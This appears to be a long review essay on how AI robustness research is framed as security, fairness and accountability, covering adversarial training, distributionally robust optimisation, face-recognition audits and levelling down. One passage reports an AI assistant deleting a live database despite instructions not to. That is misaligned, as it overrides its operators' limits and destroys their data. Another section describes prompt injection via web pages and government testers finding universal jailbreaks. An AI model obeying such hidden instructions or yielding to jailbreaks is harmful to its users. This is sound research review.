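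The overall totals don't show this disagreement. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers and Silva found 2,182, but only about 510 of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety are also safety papers in Silva's initial screening. Coverage explains part of the difference, because Roytburg and Miller's data leave out the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, but it can't explain why the studies label the same paper differently.

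Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety could include the reliability class. That class is the closest to the subject of AI reliability, but her appendices do not give its total size. They give only its share of the matched papers, which comes to roughly 830 across all of Roytburg and Miller's categories. The full class must be at least that large and could be much larger, because more than 60,000 papers fell into either reliability or general machine learning.

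The rule for adversarial robustness also affects the trend. Many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models since 2020. A researcher who defended image classifiers against attack in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would appear in Silva's count as a new safety researcher, even if their methods and motives hadn't changed. Her breakdown is consistent with some such movement. Research on defending, controlling and testing models for dangerous behaviour rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while work on interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The data can't distinguish researchers who changed subject from those who newly took up safety as a goal.

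Even this narrow class contains little work explicitly about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Control of untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Conference papers probably understate such research, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often publish new results as preprints and blog posts. Some interpretability work may also be aimed at long-term risk, which a classification by topic would not reveal.

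## What changes when robustness is framed as security?

When robustness is framed as security, researchers plan for an attacker who looks for whatever a system handles worst, and looks again after each fix. Natural conditions, such as darkness on a road, don't adapt to a pedestrian detector's weaknesses in this way. To measure the worst case, security researchers must first set a precise limit on what the attacker can do. For image classifiers, most of them settled on one mathematical rule that allows only small changes to an image. Since at least 2018, they have argued about whether any real attacker would keep to it.

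### The worst-case formula

Training normally adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this procedure:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that the pairs of x and y come from. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The "max" is the attack, which adds to the input whichever perturbation δ in a set S of allowed changes makes the loss largest. 𝔼 is the average of these worst losses over the data, and the "min" is the defence, in which training adjusts θ to make this average as small as possible.

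S usually contains every change up to some distance ε. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, a common choice of ε is 8, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 steps. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians, but for 50 of those 90, some allowed change would hide the person. Its accuracy under attack is then 40%.

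Nobody knows a fast general way to find the exact maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any that pass the limit. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, it kept reaching similar losses, which suggested that methods of this type would not find a much higher one. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, networks trained on the altered images kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

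Under the distance limit, an attacker starts with an image drawn at random from the data and can edit any of its pixels, but only slightly. Researchers usually also assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and attacks after the defender has finished. The limit is practical because a small enough change leaves the right answer the same, so nobody has to relabel the altered image. But it excludes most of what can go wrong on a road. Nightfall changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a detector could score perfectly under this limit and still miss pedestrians in the dark.

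### Would a real attacker follow these rules?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would attack a system in this way. They criticised only defences that claim to improve security, and exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random starting image and must keep any changes within a small distance limit. They then sorted attackers by what each can submit, and looked for a real product or service to match each type.

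| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | None found |
| A given input must keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look ordinary | A banned person passing guards and a face-recognition camera |
| The input must carry a certain kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
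| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attacker might well prefer an invisible change, because it is easier to deny and takes longer to discover. But Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker was limited to invisible changes. Mathematical distance is also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change by that measure.

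Many papers justified the rules with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, and that designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Malware authors have no reason to start from a random malicious program and change it as little as possible, since they can change it however they like as long as it still works. Someone impersonating another person at a checkpoint would choose a good disguise that fools both the guard and the camera over special glasses that fool only the camera.

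Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model misclassifies an ordinary image. Many of the defences they reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended models did, so this attack would succeed more often against them. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had earlier helped publish the quick way of computing adversarial examples, dissented in a separate subsection. He argued that an attacker gains more from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models than from scattered ones. He therefore wanted designers to weigh accuracy under attack against ordinary accuracy according to how often they expect to face attackers.

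In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. That break-even point implies that the defence gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on ordinary images. Whether attackers are that common depends on the system, since a spam filter faces them constantly and a car's braking system may never face one.

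The digit-recognition network from Mądry and colleagues was the strongest defence of its kind at the time. Gilmer and colleagues tested it under a looser rule, which allowed any change that left the digit legible. Changing the background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero, and drawing random lines across the image caused an error after a median of six tries. These results showed how little protection the network had against changes outside the set S, but they did not refute its designers, who had never claimed that it would resist such changes.

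Later work on deployed systems mostly supports this criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed allegedly real cases, mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It discounts such cases partly because academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, which PGD relies on. Intruders rarely publish their methods, so this is weak evidence that it never happens. The mismatch in priorities between researchers and practitioners is clearer. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*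 (2025), most research on attacks studies ways to fool a finished model, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models.

### Small changes as a test of generalisation

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers could present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning, without claiming to improve security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, developed that case in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They conceded that the small-distance rule is "highly limited" as a description of real threats, and that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But they gave two reasons to study worst-case errors even when there is no attacker.

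One reason to study attacks is that random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. A deliberate search may find the failure, and if a powerful search finds none, one is unlikely to occur by chance. Another reason is that attacks can reveal differences between models and people that ordinary accuracy does not. Some models beat humans on ordinary images, yet an attacker can push their accuracy down to random guessing or below, which suggests that they reach their answers very differently from people.

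Carlini and colleagues also argued that a network which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, because an attacker with more options can still use the small changes. The argument works for someone who uploads a file and controls every pixel in it. It is less convincing for someone at the roadside, who can paint a sign but cannot edit the image inside the car's camera.

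Evidence that robustness to small changes brings wider benefits is mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that methods which improve adversarial robustness also improve accuracy on corrupted images, as one would expect if both kinds of error had a common cause. However, *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) describes a network that was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per pixel but was easily fooled when the limit applied instead to the combined size of the change across the whole image (the ℓ2 distance). The paper presents these as only slightly different attacks, but the second test was much harder because its ℓ2 limit was high enough to permit everything the per-pixel limit permits, as well as large changes concentrated on a few pixels.

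Gilmer and colleagues had already observed that the best solutions to the small-change problem optimise that measure directly and do not seem to work against other attacks. The formula is therefore more useful for diagnosis than as a training target. A failure exposes a real weakness in what the network has learned, but a network that passes may still fail on changes outside S.

The security framing also brought a stricter standard of proof, which is valuable even to researchers who aren't concerned with attackers. Carlini and colleagues told evaluators to design new attacks for each defence and to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Evaluators who use only standard attacks may conclude that a model is robust only because they searched badly. This happened often. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker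 than reported, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number at over 50.

### Is a more robust system always better?

The researchers who argued about realistic threats mostly assumed that robustness is desirable. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) questioned this. If a government uses face recognition to track its critics, they might alter their photographs so that the system cannot identify them. Technically they are attackers, and a researcher who makes the system more robust takes away their protection. Albert and colleagues argued that adversarial techniques could help people resist or contest harmful systems, but that the field's values kept most of its members from considering this.

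Whether greater robustness is desirable depends on the application, as two examples from Gilmer and colleagues show. In one, banned people try to get past a face-recognition camera, and whether they should succeed depends on who banned them and why. In the other, a harasser alters intimate images of someone so that a social-media filter misses them, and a more robust filter protects the victim. The formula is the same in both cases because it has no term for who benefits from an error.

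To find out what researchers assumed, Albert and colleagues read the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "attack" and "poison", found 154 matches, and kept the 91 papers that dealt with attacks on a model's functioning or defences against them. Of these, 88 had impact statements. All four team members coded the 16 papers that the conference had selected as spotlights, and two coded each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion.

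| What the impact statement does | Yes | No | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Casts attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Discusses any negative impact | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Discusses harm to society other than security problems | 13 | 75 | 0 |
| Gives specific uses of the work | 36 | 52 | 0 |
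| Considers the ethics of doing the research | 5 | 83 | 0 |

Albert and colleagues concluded that most adversarial researchers at NeurIPS held both of the assumptions in the first two rows. Their figures support this better for the assumption about robustness, which 70% of statements fit, than for the one about attackers, which 43% fit. That 43% is 38 statements, which is a majority only of the 46 that took a position on attackers.

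The category "good in itself" is also questionable. Albert and colleagues associated it with statements that call robustness a prerequisite for using AI in safety-critical settings, but an author who writes this values robustness as a means to safety. A safer conclusion is that few authors said the value of robustness depends on how someone uses the system. Among the exceptions, Yang and colleagues noted that no technique for improving robustness can be restricted to beneficial applications.

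Required statements are a limited guide to what people believe. The authors wrote them to satisfy a conference rule, and two-thirds mainly repeated their conclusions. An author who did not mention surveillance may never have thought about it, or may have had firm views and left them out. Some of the 91 papers are highly theoretical, including one on estimating averages from unreliable data, and their authors may have had no particular application in mind. Albert and colleagues interviewed no one, and they said their conclusion holds only if the statements are accurate. The study is good evidence of what researchers considered normal to write about robustness in 2020, but weaker evidence of what they privately valued.

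Albert and colleagues also recorded who funded the research. Of the 91 papers, 32 had military funding, 60 had other government funding, 28 had industry funding, nine had money from non-profits or other sources, and seven had academic fellowships. Eight did not specify their funding, and two reported no outside support. The categories overlap because many papers had several funders. Albert and colleagues thought funding could shape a field's priorities, but they did not report whether military-funded authors were more likely to treat robustness as good in itself, and they had no comparison with other NeurIPS papers. Their figures therefore show that governments funded much of this research, but not that the funding changed researchers' goals.

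Some researchers have since taken up the proposal. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) starts from weaknesses much like those Gilmer and colleagues identified. For example, real attackers face whole systems and don't need to hide their changes. The paper argues that adversarial techniques are less effective as threats than the research suggests, and that people should use them for socially useful purposes.

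### Language models and agents

The worst-case formula has become harder to apply as researchers have turned to language models. In *Position*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini (2025), argue that this has slowed a field that was already slow. They say that researchers have still not solved even the small-change problem for images, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

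Their argument affects each part of the formula. The loss L is clear when a model mistakes a cat for a dog, but deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which may be wrong or open to attack. The set S is also no longer needed. It limits how much an attacker can change an image, because replacing the cat with a dog would prove nothing. But a chatbot should refuse to give dangerous help whatever the user types, so any text counts as a possible attack. The maximum is harder to find too. Text consists of separate words, which an algorithm cannot change gradually, and human experts still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Without a good estimate of the worst case, researchers cannot train against it or tell whether a defence works.

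AI agents make some of this easier and some harder. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Success is often easy to define because a researcher can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email it should not have sent. But the hidden text can take almost any form, and its effect may unfold over many steps. Companies also update their systems without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

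*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the worst-case idea by defining adversarial robustness as 1 minus the highest risk that any admissible attack creates. This definition does not need a measure of distance between texts, but someone still has to decide which attacks are admissible, and Rando and colleagues consider that problem unsolved.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show why people disagree about progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they examined. They also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours to defeat the other's, which required a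 new method. Both systems failed by a worst-case standard, but measured by the attacker's time, the better-defended one was about 40 times stronger.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. For a company that wants to deter casual misuse, making attacks harder is progress. But the comparison covers only one pair of systems and concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much weaker safeguards elsewhere, particularly in models whose parameters anyone can download.

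More capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a standard capability test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributed the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defence. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found no consistent relationship between model size and robustness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness as unsolved and says testers regularly miss failures before release. It also calls for clearer guidance on how robustness results should affect decisions about which risks to accept.

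In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues urged security researchers to leave an artificial problem for realistic ones. Rando and colleagues think the field has lost much of its ability to measure progress because of the move to realistic problems. They want each paper to state whether it aims at real-world security or scientific understanding. A paper about security can usefully demonstrate a harmful attack even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, while a scientific paper should study a narrow problem with precise rules, as the small-change research did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* also calls for simpler objectives. It warns that outsiders, who exposed weak defences for image classifiers, are unlikely to do the same for language models because testing large models costs so much.

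Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the work looks harder only because researchers are finally tackling the real problem, and that several layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce the risk enough. They reply that complicated, secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. How much the imperfections matter depends on what one successful attack could do. A spam filter is useful even if some spam gets through. But if a single success could help someone build a weapon, making attacks harder only delays the harm. AISI argues that the delay is still useful because governments and others can use it to prepare.

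## What changes when the same methods are framed as fairness?

Fairness researchers also plan for a worst case, but they look for it among groups of people, while security researchers look among possible attacks. The mathematics is almost the same, except that training aims to reduce the loss for the group where it is largest, rather than the loss from the most damaging change to an input. Even when the method is shared, the goal affects which groups researchers define and which model they choose.

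### Average error and worst-group error

Most training minimises the average loss, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. If the data contain K groups, and group k makes up a share α_k of the cases, the procedure solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$$

where R_k(θ) is the average loss in group k for a model with parameters θ. A group that makes up 10% of the cases gets 10% of the weight, so a model can do badly on it and still have a low average loss.

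Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss under the least favourable distribution in a set 𝒬, which the researcher chooses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Suppose 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of the K groups. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The problem then becomes

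$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{k}\; R_k(\theta)$$

An invented example shows how much the choice between these formulas matters. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians a car meets are adults and 10% are children, and the carmaker can choose from three detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Average error | Worst-group error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 40% | 7.6% | 40% | 36 points |
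| B | 8% | 15% | 8.7% | 15% | 7 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

An engineer who minimises average error chooses detector A, and one who minimises worst-group error chooses B. One who insists on equal error rates for adults and children chooses C, although C misses more of both than B does. All three can use the same data and tests, but they choose different detectors because they frame the problem differently and so minimise different quantities.

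For every 1,000 pedestrians, B misses 25 fewer children than A but 36 more adults, or 11 more people in total. More testing cannot settle whether that is a good exchange. A has the lower average error only because children are rare. If they made up more than about 14% of pedestrians, B would have the lower average. Near a school, where half the pedestrians might be children, A would miss 22% of people and B 11.5%. Minimising worst-group error therefore also protects against one type of distribution shift. Whatever the mix of adults and children, B never misses more than 15% of pedestrians, while A could miss up to 40%.

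### The same method with two purposes

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used DRO to protect minorities that a service cannot identify. One of its examples is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Frustrated users may give up on it, so the company collects less of their speech, and the next version may serve the remaining users with those accents even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues took their goal from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, and they treated accuracy as a resource to share out.

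A company that doesn't know its users' accents or ethnicity cannot calculate the loss for each group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore let 𝒬 contain every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original, using a measure called chi-squared divergence. The distance depends on the smallest group they want to protect, and it grows quickly as that group gets smaller. With a large enough distance, the worst loss in 𝒬 is at least as high as the loss of any group of that size, so reducing it puts a ceiling on every such group's loss. In practice, they minimise

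$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; L(\theta, x, y)-\eta\right)^2\right]$$

Training does not require anyone to label the users. It ignores every example whose loss is below the threshold η and squares the amount by which the others exceed it, so an example 2 units above the threshold counts four times as much as an example 1 unit above it.

The first test was a simulation with two groups, in which users left a service in proportion to its errors. With average-loss training, accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first. Small random differences then made one group shrink, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared from the data. With DRO, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

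Hashimoto and colleagues then built text-prediction systems from 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographics into African-American English and what they called Standard-American English. The systems were trained on five mixtures of the two dialects, with two training methods for each. A thousand crowd workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%, with a slight fall for the majority dialect. These results are encouraging but indirect, because the workers did not necessarily speak the dialects they were assigned and nobody observed a real service losing its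 users.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects whichever examples have high losses, and those examples may not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore called it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. They also noticed a conflict with security. Statisticians traditionally protect a model from corrupted data by discarding outliers, while DRO gives outliers more weight. An attacker can plant bad data that looks like a minority with a high loss. They wrote that it was an open question whether an algorithm could protect unknown minorities and also resist such an attacker.

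A year later, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used DRO against spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most of the training data but not in general. For one task, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model can score well on average by using the background, but it then fails on those birds. The other two tasks were recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

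This time the researchers knew the groups, because they had defined them by combining each label with the misleading feature. DRO still failed at first. Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the loss in every group close to zero and leaves the worst-group formula with nothing to correct. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% with or without DRO. The researchers then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large parameters or ending the training early. DRO makes a difference under these conditions because a network that can't fit every example has to accept more errors in one group to reduce them in another.

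The table below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on new data, after Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method. "Reweighting" means sampling every group equally often.

| Task | Average-loss training | Reweighting | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

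DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Simple reweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentence task.

Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang worked on both papers, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both, although neither paper gives long-term risk as its aim. The formulas are similar, but the framings led to different studies. In 2018 the researchers assumed they could not see the groups, asked users whether they were satisfied, and warned against using the method where the wrong minority might benefit. In 2019 they mentioned equity as one reason to care about uneven accuracy, then chose groups that would reveal a shortcut in the model. The smallest group in the celebrity data was blond men, who are a good test of whether a model has confused hair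 colour with gender, but few fairness researchers would choose them as a group that needs protection.

### "Gender Shades" as a reliability audit

Fairness researchers have also changed how people test finished products. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Existing sets of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using two categories because the products did. These were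 the error rates in 2017:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these figures as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would mean the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. But they are almost certainly the share of people in each group whom the software mislabelled, because the Microsoft and IBM figures average to the overall rates when weighted by group size, as they must if they are shares of people.

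This was a reliability test in the ordinary sense. The auditors specified easy conditions (posed portraits in fairly steady light) and measured how often each product worked correctly. The fairness framing influenced whom they tested and how they divided the results. NIST had already compared products' results by sex and by country of origin, as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

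The make-up of a test set can hide a failure. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of an older US government benchmark. If Microsoft's software had the same error rate for each group on that mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%. Dividing the results by only one characteristic also hides much of the problem. Microsoft's software mislabelled 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, which look like two separate, moderate weaknesses. Dividing the results by both gender and skin type shows that most of the errors in each category involved darker-skinned women.

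Differences in photo quality can't fully explain the gap. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose parliament had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, since it may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They also left open whether similar gaps would appear in other tasks, such as identifying a particular person.

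All three companies updated their products within seven months, according to a summary of Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 (apparently percentage points) for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product erred on 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.50%.

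The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity helped. Nobody had audited Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we can't tell whether their products were improving too. Buolamwini and Gebru had also offered the portraits for download, so the companies could have tuned their software to them. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that researchers still struggle to understand what audits achieve in the real world.

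### Can equality make everyone worse off?

In the audited products, inequality and overall error fell together, but this doesn't always happen. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods close the gap between groups partly by making the software worse for the group it served best. They call this levelling down, a term from a long-standing philosophical objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

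They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers first move to "high risk" some of the Black patients it had rated "low risk" with little confidence. The software now catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, but a gap remains. The designers can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The software then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

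This can happen without anyone intending it. Designers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule, and changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly. They can bring the better-served group down by changing only those predictions, but raising the other group to match it would mean changing predictions that are probably right. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a well-calibrated model, moving both groups towards the middle is optimal.

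To see whether this happens in practice, they ran standard examples from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, two popular sets of fairness tools. In the results they present, the tools improved the figures for the worse-off group and worsened them for the better-off group. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the detection rate for every group on average. Researchers often report only the gap between groups, which hides such losses.

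Worse performance for one group does not by itself prove that the harm was pointless. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that their tool tests cannot settle this, and the three pedestrian detectors show why. Compared with A, detector C looks like a harsh trade-off in which adults lose 16 percentage points and children gain 20. Only someone who knows that B is available can see that C is needlessly worse for both groups. A fair test of a fairness method therefore requires knowing which other models the designers could have built.

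One reply is that equality is valuable in itself, so C is better than B in at least one respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers value only equality. Most egalitarians also care about how well people fare, so they can say that C is fairer than B but worse overall. In machine learning, Kuppler and colleagues defended strict equality by arguing that nobody obviously deserves a higher chance of error than anyone else. That is a good reason to dislike A's treatment of children, but a poor reason to choose C, which raises everyone's chance of error above B's.

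Another reply is that taking something from the better-off group can help others indirectly. US colleges have traditionally spent far more on prominent men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to raise every team to the same level, so fairness may require cutting the men's budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this argument for scarce goods and entrenched privileges but not for cancer screening, because finding one patient's cancer does not use up anything another patient needs. This is less clear when a hospital has only enough scans to follow up a fixed number of patients, because flagging more Black patients then means flagging fewer white ones. White patients' loss would then benefit Black patients, which makes it redistribution.

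Concern for equality can also be a reason to oppose levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure treated Black and white residents equally, since neither could use the pools, but it showed that the city preferred no public pools to integrated ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down deepens stigma and weakens solidarity, effects that people who care about equality have reason to oppose.

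The objection is weaker against worst-group error, because anyone who minimises it prefers B to C. But the measure has a related flaw, because it ranks B equal to a fourth detector that misses 15% of adults and 15% of children, even though that detector misses almost twice as many adults and no fewer children. A designer needs a further rule to break the tie, such as choosing the lower average error. Giving extra weight to the worse-off group avoids the problem. If the carmaker counts each missed child as more than 1.44 missed adults, B beats A, and no positive weights can make C or the fourth detector better than B.

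Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group and then choosing the most accurate model that meets it. If no group's error may exceed 25%, B and C both qualify, and the rule selects B because it is more accurate. Setting the limit is still a moral choice, since a limit of 45% would select A instead. The three-detector example also leaves out the false alarms that come with higher detection rates. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily will make the car brake more often for shadows, just as more sensitive cancer screening sends more healthy people for tests.

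### Fairness after a distribution shift

A worst-group guarantee covers changes in how many people belong to each group, but not changes within a group. B's 15% error rate for children could rise after dark, and by more than the rate for adults. Li and colleagues found a real example, a night-time gap between women and men. Sagawa and colleagues left shifts beyond their chosen groups to future work. A company can therefore meet a fairness standard in its own tests and fail it in use without changing the software.

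Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the ethics and safety fields work separately, one may rediscover tools that the other already has. This is likely to happen with distribution shift, because researchers in both fields can measure each group's error before and after a shift. A fairness researcher could still object to a model whose average error barely changed, if one group accounted for most of the increase in error.

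## What changes when the goal is accountability or social good?

Researchers who audit a product for fairness usually ask how its errors affect different groups. Those concerned with accountability also ask whether the product works at all, who claimed it did, and who must answer for the damage if it doesn't. People in AI for social good judge a product by whether it helps the clinic, agency or charity that uses it. Studying the model alone can't settle these questions, because the answers may depend on how a hospital defines a disease or whether a nurse can darken a room.

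### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that much of the harm people attribute to AI comes from products that don't work. Michigan's MiDAS software falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the people it accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The main problem was that the accusations were false, and a debate about how MiDAS should balance efficiency against fairness would have missed it.

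Raji and colleagues call the belief that a deployed system basically works the "functionality assumption", and they find it among AI's critics as well as its sellers. Fairness researchers who trade accuracy against equality often assume that the model was accurate before they constrained it. Auditors of hiring software check that it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely check whether its scores relate to the job, so a useless product can look respectable because its selection rates are equal.

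They also apply the argument to fears that people will lose control of a highly intelligent machine. In 2022 they called these fears extremely premature, since AI has to be able to do a job before it can be too good at it. This part of the argument is weaker, because an agent that works badly can still be dangerous if someone thinks it capable enough to give it access to something valuable. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

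From a public database of over 800 incidents and controversies, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm, and grouped them by cause. They then looked for remedies in existing US law, mostly consumer protection. They argue that failure is easier to act on than injustice: "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find."

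| Failure | Types | Example | Legal remedy that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Impossible in principle; impossible with the data available | Inferring "criminality" from faces | Action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over deceptive claims |
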